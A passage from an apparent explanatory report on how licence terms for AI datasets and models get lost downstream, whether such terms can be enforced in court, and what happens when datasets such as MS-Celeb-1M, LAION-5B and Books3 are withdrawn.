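The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% may come from differences in the studies' methods rather than from developers becoming more careful. The 2025 study included models whether or not they declared their data, while the 2026 study included only models that did. The 2026 study also counted each pairing of model and application once for every dataset behind the model, so a few well-documented models could have raised the figure.

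The 35.5% also depends heavily on the researchers' rule that an application must include the terms of any AI-specific license on the model it uses. In 84.9% of the violations, the application had only permissive terms while the model had an AI-specific license. Without the violations that involve such models, the rate would be about 5%. When the researchers used two older compatibility tables that lack rules for AI-specific licenses, they got rates of 3.2% and 1.1%. The rule makes sense for an application that comes with the model's weights, but is doubtful for one that only fetches them.

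Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, used a different rule and found conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains. They counted a conflict whenever the downstream license was more permissive than the upstream one in any respect. By this standard, an MIT-licensed application that loads an Apache-licensed model is in conflict, although programmers routinely combine MIT and Apache code and hardly anyone objects.

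### Models made from other models

The evidence is stronger where developers turn one model into another, because whoever publishes a fine-tuned model clearly has to pass on the restrictions.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licenses of parent models and their descendants in 320,065 cases. The license had changed in about 15% of them, mostly to more permissive terms. Models under Google's Gemma license most often changed to Apache or MIT, even though the Gemma license requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. The researchers suspect that pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action.

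Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* that, of 908,449 models with a declared parent or descendant, about 13% had lost restrictive terms that applied to a model they descended from. In 8% of fine-tuning steps, the developer had replaced a restrictive license with a permissive one. Han and colleagues suggest that people who spend their own money and data on fine-tuning wrongly assume that the result is entirely theirs.

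Adapters are small files of changes that a user loads together with the original model. Licenses were missing from 56.7% of the adapters, but from only 4.5% of the parent models. This may matter less than it appears to, because an adapter's user still needs the original model and can find its license there.

These figures are much lower than the losses at the application step. But they don't measure how often restrictions survive fine-tuning, because the totals include permissively licensed parent models, which had no restrictions to lose.

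### Missing license texts and notices

Permissive licenses survived best in the July study, but often only the label was passed on. In the February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues looked for the required license text and copyright notice in chains where every component had an MIT, Apache or BSD license.

| | Number checked | Full license text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
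| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both the text and a notice. The researchers searched by file name, so they will have missed some texts in unusual places, but not nearly enough to change the result.

For the few models that had complete documents, applications preserved the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). The conditions of permissive licenses are therefore met about as rarely as the heavier obligations, which survived in less than 7% of chains. The objection from StarCoder applies here too, since an application that only fetches a model may have no duty to reproduce its notice.

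Jewitt and colleagues call this gap between labels and documents "permissive washing". Users probably face little legal risk when the publisher owns the work, because someone who advertised a model as MIT-licensed would struggle to sue people for relying on that label. The risk is greater when the publisher took the material from somebody else, because the publisher had no right to license it that way.

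The audit also suggests why use restrictions get lost. An MIT license file is easy to include and doesn't forbid any use, yet nearly all the publishers on Hugging Face left it out. Many developers who drop a RAIL are therefore probably careless or confused, rather than trying to escape its restrictions. Website design also contributes, because Hugging Face asks for the license as a field at the top of the model's readme, while GitHub projects conventionally keep the full text in a separate file.

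### Why copyleft does better in applications

In the July study, copyleft terms survived 39.0% of the steps from model to application, compared with 4.2% for AI-specific terms. One reason is that companies have decades of experience with copyleft. Tools such as Black Duck and FOSSology warn a developer whose program depends on GPL code, and many companies run them before every release. No equivalent tool warns a developer about a ban on surveillance in a model's license.

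The comparison also favors copyleft because the licenses have different requirements. The GPL can require a whole program to be licensed under the GPL, so compliance is visible in the program's license label. A RAIL for a model lets the application's code have any license, as long as the developer passes the restrictions on to the model's users. A developer could do so entirely in a contract and still be counted in the study as having dropped the terms.

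Some licenses will also match by coincidence. Most applications have permissive licenses, so most applications of permissive models would too, even if developers never looked at the model's license. The 2025 study makes it possible to estimate how many of the matches are coincidental.

| Type of license | Share of all license labels in applications | Share of models' licenses that applications matched |
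|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 6.3% | 25.3% |
| AI-specific | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Permissive licenses matched barely more often than chance, so their high survival rate is almost no evidence of whether developers respect them. AI-specific licenses matched slightly more often than chance, but were still extremely rare. Copyleft matched four times as often, which suggests that it influences some developers. But some of them may prefer copyleft and choose both their models and their own licenses accordingly.

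Copyleft terms survived only 0.9% of the steps from dataset to model in the July study. Familiar software tools don't help at those steps, and lawyers disagree about whether the terms apply at all.

### Platform warnings

Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licenses of upstream components beside a project's own license and to warn about conflicts. Many conflicts would be easy to fix. A prototype tool in the 2025 study found at least one compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

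Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to active, popular projects to see how developers would respond. Developers confirmed 11, denied nine, and had not answered the other 40 reports when the paper was written. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses, and developers had fixed four of them. So warnings would probably correct some honest mistakes, although an automatic message may be easier to ignore than a report from a researcher.

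A warning can include only the terms that a publisher declares. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Qwen, which accounts for 19.2% of the 500 models examined, has a usage policy that its model cards don't mention. A developer who reads the card sees only a permissive license, usually Apache. In such cases the publisher, rather than anyone downstream, left the policy out.

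### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their licenses in a form that software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe datasets and models too. According to the July study, no tool fills in these lists automatically for AI, so publishers would have to do it themselves, and most don't even declare their training data.

Han and colleagues built a tool that shows what a complete record of a model's ancestry could reveal. One Llama-based model on Hugging Face lists three parents, but the tool followed their declared histories and found 19 ancestors, including one whose license bans commercial use. A developer might not have thought to look for that license, and finding it by hand would have taken hours.

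The tool relies on what publishers declare, so it can't detect when a developer has secretly trained a model on another model's answers. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a way to fill in missing records. Even from a perfect list of ingredients, the laboratory in the example would learn only that the city's tool contains its model, not that detectives use it.

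### Gated downloads

Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to add contracts or gated access rather than rely on labels alone. StarCoder's checkbox is both a contract and a gate. It shows the restrictions to the person downloading the model and makes it harder for them to claim later that they never agreed. Hugging Face also requires them to share their contact information, so BigCode knows whom to ask if something goes wrong.

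But a gate binds only the people who download the model through it. BigCode's license lets them share the model, so somebody who gets a copy from another page may never see the checkbox. A gate also can't check whether people tell the truth about their plans. Gating would work better if each new publisher had to add its own gate, but then BigCode would need a way to find the publishers who didn't.

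### Tracking how people use a model

McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, concluded in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". Code scanners can find a restricted model in an application, but usually can't detect what the application's users do with it. A scanner would find the same command in a program that helps a museum sort photographs and in one that helps the police identify protesters.

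McDuff and colleagues discuss two techniques that might help. A fingerprint is a hidden behavior, such as a peculiar answer to a secret question, that lets the owner recognize a model even after someone has renamed it. A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that identifies its source. Both could help an owner prove that a company uses its model, but not what the company uses it for. To check for a fingerprint, the owner also has to query the system, and the city is unlikely to let a laboratory do that with a private police database.

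Someone therefore has to report the forbidden use. McDuff and colleagues suggest public forums where people can post suspected violations, as they already do for open-source licenses. The most useful reports would probably come from employees, journalists and people a system has harmed, because they can learn why an organization uses it.

Hugging Face has acted on at least one complaint involving the license of an upstream component. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how it took down a fine-tuned model that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Staff cited a custom license on one of the model's upstream components and said that people were clearly using the model for political purposes, which the license forbade. Hugging Face at first redacted its public record of the request, but after press coverage it said that the request had come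 from the rights holder.

The restriction in this case reached a downstream model, but mainly because the model was publicly hosted on Hugging Face, which could delete it. The vendor in the example could keep its face-matching tool on its own servers, where Hugging Face couldn't remove it. The case is also an uncomfortable precedent for people who want use restrictions to protect the weak, because it protected the leader of an authoritarian state.

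## Can license terms be enforced against AI companies?

A creator may need to go to court to stop a company that ignores their terms on its own servers, where no hosting site can intervene. Judges in several countries have enforced open-source licenses against ordinary software companies, but AI companies have better defenses because it is often unclear whether they needed the license.

### The steps of a claim

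Someone who sues over copied code first has to show that they own it, which can be difficult in a project with many contributors. Christoph Hellwig, who had written parts of Linux, sued the software company VMware in Germany for using Linux code in a closed-source product. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in 2016 because he had not shown precisely enough which of his own contributions VMware had used, and he lost his appeal in 2019. American authors generally also have to register a work with the Copyright Office before suing over it.

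The claim an author can bring then depends on whether the company broke a condition of the license or only a promise. Suppose a license lets people copy a program on condition that they keep the author's name on it. Someone who deletes the name has no permission to copy, so the copying infringes copyright. If the user only promised to keep the name, they still have permission to copy after breaking the promise, so the author can sue only for breach of contract.

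What the author can win depends on whether the claim is for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and someone who gave code away may not have lost any money. For infringement, a court can award the infringer's profits or order the copying to stop. If the author registered the work in time, American law also allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

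The author also needs evidence, and may need a court order to find out what an AI company trained on. Even with evidence, an American company can plead fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission, depending largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, the company never needed the license, so breaking the license's conditions in training doesn't infringe copyright.

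### Jacobsen v. Katzer

The leading American decision on open-source license conditions arose from a dispute over model-train software. Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that wrote software for programming the chips in model locomotives. A rival company run by Matthew Katzer copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names, copyright notices and description of changes that the project's Artistic License required. The trial court refused to order Katzer to stop, reasoning that Jacobsen had given everyone broad permission and could sue only for breach of contract.

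In 2008 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed. The license gave permission "provided that" users did certain things, and under California law those words usually create a condition. Breaking such a condition in an open-source license could therefore be copyright infringement. The court also rejected the idea that authors who charge nothing have no economic interest to protect, since credit can bring a project new users and contributors.

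The trial court again refused to grant Jacobsen a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he had not shown that he was likely to suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled in 2010, about four years after the lawsuit began, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and stop using the code.

Later that year the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, limited which license conditions can be enforced through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, players of an online game had broken its license by using a program that played for them. The court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves a right that copyright reserves, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, software companies could turn any behavior they disliked into infringement.

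Attribution requirements pass this test easily because they govern copying and distribution, but a ban on surveillance may not. The city using the face-matching tool could break the ban on police use without infringing anyone's copyright. A copyright claim would be stronger against the vendor if it distributed the model without passing on the restrictions, because distribution requires the copyright owner's permission. But this assumes that someone owns copyright in the model's weights.

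### Why terms on AI models may be weak

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley question that assumption. They argue that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. Like Stephen Thaler's picture, much of what models generate also lacks a human author, so a developer may have no copyright in the outputs to license either.

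Copyright protects the machine code that a compiler produces, although no human wrote those numbers, because the compiler translates source code that a person wrote. No person first wrote a readable version of a model's weights, so that reasoning doesn't extend to them. Developers could claim a narrower copyright based on their creative choices in selecting data and designing the training. This claim seems more plausible for a small, carefully assembled training set than for a scrape of most of the public internet.

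Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract, but Henderson and Lemley warn that a contract claim may fail too. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to the same thing as copyright, so a contract that forbids copying material Congress has left free for everyone to copy may be unenforceable. American courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 1996, one appeals court enforced a license that limited the use of a telephone directory on disc, even though copyright doesn't protect telephone numbers. In 2022, another rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, against Google for allegedly copying its transcriptions.

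Henderson and Lemley think that terms against building competing models are even weaker than terms against harmful use. A court is more likely to see a substitute for copyright in a promise not to train on a model's answers than in a promise not to run a disinformation campaign, because only the first closely resembles copyright's control over copying.

They don't think every such term should be enforceable, because some obstruct honest research or let companies claim ownership of material that should be free. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. California has combined legislation with license terms. Its AI Transparency Act makes large developers require their licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a violation has 96 hours to revoke the license. Because these duties come from legislation, state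 and local lawyers can enforce them whether or not anyone owns the weights.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no model creator that had sought damages or an injunction under such terms, although some had suspended accounts. Microsoft came close in December 2024, when it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get past the safeguards on an image-generation service. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. But Microsoft was protecting a service on its own computers, and it relied mainly on laws against computer intrusion and similar wrongs. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer could stop someone from misusing weights they have already downloaded.

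### Contracts, access controls and other countries

Contract claims are more promising when the creator can show a loss. In 2017 a federal court in California let Artifex, which makes software for processing PDF files, sue the Korean company Hancom for breaching the GPL as a contract as well as for infringement. Artifex also sold a paid license, so the court could measure the loss by the fee Hancom had avoided. Most volunteers sell nothing comparable, and even a large company can struggle to prove damages. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes an appeal hearing where a judge questioned the contract damages that X Corp. wanted from nonprofits that had collected posts from its site.

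A contract might also help people who don't own the copyright. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports open-source projects, has sued Vizio as a buyer of the company's televisions. It argues that the GPL is a contract partly for the benefit of people who receive the software, so buyers can demand the source code themselves. In 2023 a California state court refused to dismiss the case before trial. Similar reasoning might one day help the man in the earlier example whom police arrested because of a false match.

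Technical barriers can support a different claim, because American law prohibits bypassing some measures that control access to copyrighted works. In October 2026, a federal judge let a group of YouTube creators continue their lawsuit against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, over videos it had allegedly scraped to train AI. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's protections, though the creators still have to prove it. This route is much less useful to someone who publishes code for anyone to download, since there is no barrier to bypass.

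European law gives dataset creators more legal options than US law does. The European Union, unlike the United States, grants a separate right over databases that took substantial investment to assemble. In 2015 the EU's highest court also held that the owner of a database protected by neither this right nor copyright may restrict its use by contract. Preemption would therefore be much less of an obstacle in the EU.

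European courts have also awarded significant sums for breaches of open-source licenses. In 2024 a Paris court ordered the telecommunications company Orange to pay more than €650,000 to Entr'ouvert, a small software cooperative, for violating the GPL. But the lawsuit took more than a decade, and Orange had used the code in an ordinary product rather than to train a model.

The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a nonprofit that publishes court decisions, sued the AI legal assistant Caseway for copyright infringement in November 2024. *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (So, 2026) reports that they settled on confidential terms. *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute* (Zhang and Wang) notes that no court tested the allegations. CanLII may have got what it wanted, but the settlement set no precedent for other database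 owners to use.

### Doe v. GitHub

The main American test of code licenses against AI companies began in November 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The companies had trained Copilot on public GitHub projects, including the plaintiffs' own. The programmers alleged that it sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without the names, notices and license terms that came with it.

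The plaintiffs relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids people to remove copyright information from a work. They did not bring an ordinary infringement claim, although *Jacobsen* might have supported one. The DMCA claim had financial advantages, because a court can award $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and authors generally don't have to register their work first. The original complaint estimated 3.6 million violations, which would have cost the companies $9 billion at the minimum rate. The companies could also have responded to an infringement claim by arguing fair use.

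The strategy failed in September 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot had not removed anything from the plaintiffs' code by generating new code without their names. The court did accept that the plaintiffs faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the claim.

The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped copyright information from the code before training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier, and said their complaint "is not about training". A programmer with evidence of such stripping could therefore still bring a better-prepared case. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported the companies, also acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that close similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information.

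The trial court has yet to decide the two remaining claims, both for breach of contract. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* explains that the court had earlier let the claim over open-source licenses continue but dismissed the requests for punitive damages and for the companies' unjust gains. The programmers might still win a ruling that the licenses bind AI companies, or an order to provide attribution. They are unlikely to win billions, because they would have to show what the missing attribution cost them.

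Opinions on the ruling differ even among groups outside the AI industry. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed it on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that feared the plaintiffs' theory would create a broad new source of liability. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes Duane O'Brien, head of the Open Source Initiative, as saying that the court had not decided whether the companies honored the licenses. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy warned that the decision is "very easy to overread".

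Some coding tools can now detect when a suggestion matches public code and either block it or show the user which license applies. These features help careful users comply with licenses, but they can leave authors with fewer copied passages to show a court.

### Fastcase v. Alexi

The GitHub programmers had offered their code to everyone on standard terms, but Fastcase, an American legal database company, negotiated a contract with a known customer. In December 2021 it agreed to supply court decisions, with daily updates, to Alexi, a Canadian company that used AI to help prepare legal research memos. The contract allowed use for "internal research purposes" and banned commercial use and any use that competed with Fastcase.

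Alexi later launched an AI research service that customers could question directly. Fastcase ended the contract and sued in November 2025. Nobody owns the text of American court decisions, so the lawsuit depends on contract, trademark and trade-secret claims. According to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, Fastcase asked for money, an injunction and the destruction of the trained data and model weights. If the court granted that last request, a dispute over a contract would have led to the destruction of a trained model.

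The companies disagree about what "internal" means. Fastcase (2025) says in its complaint that the word covered research by Alexi's own staff lawyers. Alexi replies that its software does the research inside Alexi's systems, that customers see only the result, as they always did, and that the contract never mentions humans. Alexi also says a Fastcase executive gave it permission to display the text of cases (LawSites, 2026).

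Alexi has the better argument about commercial use. It was already selling memos when Fastcase signed the contract, so a complete ban on commercial use would have made the data useless to Alexi. Fastcase's argument about competition is stronger, because customers can now do research and read full decisions on Alexi, much as they could in a legal database. But both companies redacted large parts of their filings, and the hidden passages may contain better evidence.

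Fastcase put pressure on Alexi before the court ruled on their contract dispute by stopping the daily updates on December 3, 2025. Two weeks later, a judge refused to issue an emergency order to resume them. According to an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, the judge found the harm Alexi predicted too speculative. Both sides then asked the court to decide the contract dispute without a trial, and the judge scheduled arguments for July 8, 2026.

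Alexi says Fastcase's real motive for suing was commercial. The contract gave any company that bought Alexi an option to buy Fastcase's whole archive without restrictions. Alexi alleges this worried Clio, the legal software company that was acquiring Fastcase's parent for about $1 billion. Fastcase answers that its motive doesn't matter if Alexi broke the contract. If Fastcase wins, data suppliers will have more reason to use old, broadly worded restrictions against new AI products, including when they mainly want to get rid of a competitor.

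A volunteer who publishes a dataset once has no daily updates to withhold if a company breaks the license. Fastcase had a signed contract and provided a continuing service, but it has still had to argue about clauses that its own side drafted before most people had heard of generative AI.

### Does copyleft reach a trained model?

In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation asked Anthropic to share its models with users under a free license, along with the training settings and source code. The foundation holds the copyright to *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Richard Stallman, and publishes it under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft license. The book was apparently among the training data at issue in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors. According to a summary in the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026),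 the foundation generally avoids lawsuits, but said that if it did sue over an infringement, it would demand freedom for users as part of any resolution.

This was a request, and no court has found that Anthropic must grant it. The foundation would first have to show that training on the book required permission, and American courts have reached different results on whether training is fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that one federal judge decided Meta's use of books was fair and that the authors have asked to appeal. But in September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had built a search tool using material derived from the legal summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court explicitly said this was not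 a generative AI case. ROSS was also building a rival to Westlaw, whereas Anthropic's chatbot is a poor substitute for a biography of Stallman.

The foundation would also need to show that the model contains a copy or adaptation of the book. Two European courts reached different conclusions on related questions in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because the weights did not store the photographs. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. Both decisions could be right, since the models and evidence differed. It is easier to argue that a model contains a copy if it has memorized long passages than if it has learned only general patterns.

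Anthropic also keeps its models on its own servers instead of distributing them, which gives it the same advantage as a company that runs a web service with modified GPL code. A developer that publishes its weights would be more exposed. If either developer's model reproduced a chapter in an answer, that would be a more obvious violation, but the violation would be in the passage itself and wouldn't necessarily make the whole model a derivative work.

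Even if the foundation won on all of this, a court would probably order Anthropic to pay damages or stop infringing rather than publish its models. A company caught with GPL code in a closed program can normally remove the code and keep its own work private. Similarly, Anthropic could pay for one book or leave it out of the next model. The foundation could ask for free models in a settlement, but Anthropic would have little reason to agree when the alternatives are far cheaper.

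If copyleft applied to models generally, developers would find it hard to comply. Large training sets contain works under several licenses that each require derivatives to use that same license, and one model can't be entirely under all of them. Also, if nobody owns copyright in weights, as Henderson and Lemley argue, a developer who released a model under the GPL would have no copyright with which to stop another company from making it proprietary. For now, copyleft is a much stronger argument against someone who republishes code than against someone who trains on it.

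### What a volunteer can afford

The cheapest step is to ask the company to follow the license. When Wang and colleagues reported license conflicts to active projects, most never replied, but some developers fixed the problem. If the request fails, a maintainer can spend more, but the expensive options aren't always the most useful. The table gives approximate costs in the United States.

| Step | Cost | What it can achieve | Main limit |
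|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice to a hosting site | Free | Removal of a copied file | The uploader can dispute it, and the maintainer must then sue to keep the file offline |
| Copyright Claims Board | $100 in fees | Up to $30,000 | The company can refuse to take part |
| Federal lawsuit | $405 filing fee, plus lawyers who can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars | Damages and an injunction | It may take years |

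Takedown notices work best when someone has posted recognizable code on a site like GitHub, and they don't help against a model on a company's private servers. To have model weights removed from Hugging Face, a maintainer would have to explain how a file of numbers infringes the copyright in their code.

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the US Copyright Office, accepts cases from people without lawyers. But it can't hear contract claims or cases against companies based abroad. An American AI company can opt out of the proceeding, and the maintainer must then decide whether to sue in federal court.

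Individuals have sometimes enforced copyleft cheaply in Germany, where a copyright holder can send a formal warning and demand a signed promise to pay a penalty for any later violation. Patrick McHardy, a contributor to Linux's networking code, collected money from companies this way. In 2016 his own project suspended him over how he enforced the license, and other developers worried that he would scare companies away from Linux. He could pursue these companies because they sold devices containing Linux, which he could buy and inspect, but a programmer can't inspect a private model this way.

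Maintainers can get help paying for a lawsuit. The Software Freedom Conservancy funded Hellwig's case and brought the one against Vizio. In a class action, lawyers combine many small claims and take a share of any winnings. But they need the prospect of a large award to take on such a case, and the Ninth Circuit has just made one less likely for programmers whose code appears in Copilot's answers.

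A richer plaintiff can harm a defendant long before a final judgment. ROSS shut down in 2021 because of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled against the company. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that ROSS is now trying to return and that Clio has sued to avoid supplying it with court decisions again. A volunteer suing Microsoft would be the poorer party and would run out of money first.

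## What happens when a dataset or model is withdrawn?

Someone who can't afford to sue an AI company may still be able to get a dataset or model taken off the internet. Its creators can delete it, and so can the site that hosts the files. People whose works or faces are in a dataset normally can't delete it themselves, so they have to persuade or compel the creators or the host to do it.

Most users download a dataset once and keep it, whereas build tools download npm packages repeatedly. Withdrawing a dataset therefore rarely causes an outage like the one caused by left-pad's removal. It mainly blocks new users who can't find another copy.

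### Two face datasets

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help others train facial-recognition systems. It contained about 10 million photos of 100,000 people, collected from the web. Besides celebrities, these people included journalists, activists and academics who had never agreed to take part. The DukeMTMC dataset came from eight surveillance cameras that recorded people on Duke University's campus in 2014. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the dataset's creators did not have consent from the people they recorded and shared the footage openly with researchers in the United States, Europe and China.

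In spring 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on datasets of pictures of people, drawing on research by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Few of the people pictured probably knew they were in a dataset. Duke's researchers took their dataset down on June 2, and Microsoft removed its own at around the same time. Both made the decision themselves, but under pressure from outsiders.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite these two datasets, a third one, or modified versions of them. They had to check the papers themselves because a citation alone doesn't prove that anyone used the data. Researchers had used the withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals, according to a summary in *Multimodal datasets* (2021).

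Some of the data spread as exact copies. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found MS-Celeb-1M on Academic Torrents, where users download files from one another's computers, so deleting the official page does not stop these downloads.

Other researchers had also published derivatives under new names. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, consists of images of pedestrians cut out of the original video, used to train programs to recognize the same person on another camera. A cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with about 5.8 million photos became a standard training set for face recognition. The original creators couldn't delete these derivatives from other people's websites, and a student who downloads one may never visit the original page and so may not learn that the data was withdrawn.

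Academic habits probably helped keep the data in use. To show that a new method beats older ones, researchers have to test it on the same data.

Some later evidence points to a decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that only four projects on GitHub were using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But the researchers found these four through Google, and their searches on GitHub itself found no machine-learning systems that used any of the withdrawn datasets. They could easily have missed a project that used a renamed derivative. Newer face datasets had also appeared by then, so the decline may have little to do with the withdrawal. Both counts are several years old, and neither covers what companies do in private.

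### Withdraw, clean or restrict?

Withdrawing a dataset also hinders people who want to study its faults. In 2020, researchers who had found offensive labels in Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, recommended removing the worst categories. ImageNet's creators had planned similar removals after judging 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. The creators of Tiny Images instead withdrew the whole dataset. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) notes that researchers keep using copies of datasets retired in this way.

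*Multimodal datasets* argues that withdrawal is often the easiest response but the wrong one, because outsiders need access to such datasets to examine them. It recommends a stricter license that limits use outside research. But such licenses have a poor record. *An Ethical Highlighter* gives the example of MegaFace, another face dataset. Creative Commons licenses prohibited commercial use of 69% of its images, but companies obtained the dataset anyway, and the creators had no easy way to stop them.

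A third proposal is to have an independent organization look after a dataset for as long as anyone uses it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) calls this noble but doubts anyone would pay for it, since researchers earn recognition for new results rather than maintenance. A steward would also have the same problem with existing copies, unless it had controlled access from the start.

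### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

LAION, a German nonprofit, cleaned its LAION-5B dataset and published it again. The dataset, first released in 2022, listed more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The images stayed on their original websites. Stability AI and its partners used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a version from which it had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organizations. Anyone who had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the same links, but LAION couldn't force them to.

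LAION-5B contains links to images, so someone who starts from an old copy still has to download each image. If a website has deleted a picture, its link no longer works. The owner of a photo can therefore keep it from new users of the dataset by taking it offline, even without LAION's help. The people in the Duke footage had no such option because that dataset contained the video itself. Neither withdrawing a dataset nor deleting the original picture removes images that a developer has already downloaded.

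The cleaned release didn't change the models that developers had already trained on the original. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. The AI company Runway had published that model on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak but soon dropped the request.

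Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024. It gave no public explanation, so a connection with Thiel's report is plausible but unconfirmed. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, as in the left-pad incident, until their developers pointed them to another copy. People who had already saved the file could still generate images.

Another Hugging Face account soon posted a mirror, with a note that it is not affiliated with Runway. The model's license, a RAIL, permitted this by granting an irrevocable right to copy and share the model. Hobbyists had also published thousands of fine-tuned versions. Hugging Face could have deleted the mirror but left it up, so the model remained easy to find on the same site.

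### Books3

The people who assembled Books3 did not want to withdraw it. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released the dataset in 2020 so that small teams could train models on books, as large companies did. Jewitt and colleagues recount that it contained 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library, and circulated under an MIT license label. The label gave no one permission to use the books, because only their copyright holders could grant it. Books3 then became part of the Pile, a large text collection that many developers used for training.

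In August 2023, the website The Eye stopped hosting the Books3 dataset after receiving a takedown notice from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders. The alliance did not need a court order or the consent of Shawn Presser, who had compiled the dataset.

The takedown of Books3 came too late to affect several well-known models. Jewitt and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on it. Meta had released both Llama 1 and Llama 2 before the takedown, and admitted in early 2024 that it had trained them on parts of the dataset. Bloomberg told *The Atlantic* that it would leave Books3 out of future versions of its model. This commitment constrained future training, but it was voluntary and did not change the existing model.

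Copies of Books3 also survived its takedown. Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* reports that, according to the authors and publishers suing Meta, former researcher Stephen Roller testified in 2026 that he had torrented Books3 while working there. Roller kept a copy until about a year before testifying and deleted it because of "all this litigation". The plaintiffs also say that Meta itself had copies when Roller left in January 2023. Meta replies that Roller may have downloaded the dataset for his own use and that the deleted copy was on a personal computer. Even on Meta's account, a copy outlasted the takedown by about two years, and the threat of litigation seems to have contributed more to its deletion than the takedown did.

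Authors could object to Books3 because they could find out about it. Meta's paper on the first Llama model named the dataset, while the paper on Llama 2 described the training data only as a new mix from public sources. A company that has learned from the objections to Books3 may stop publishing what it trains on, which would make the next such dataset harder to remove.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

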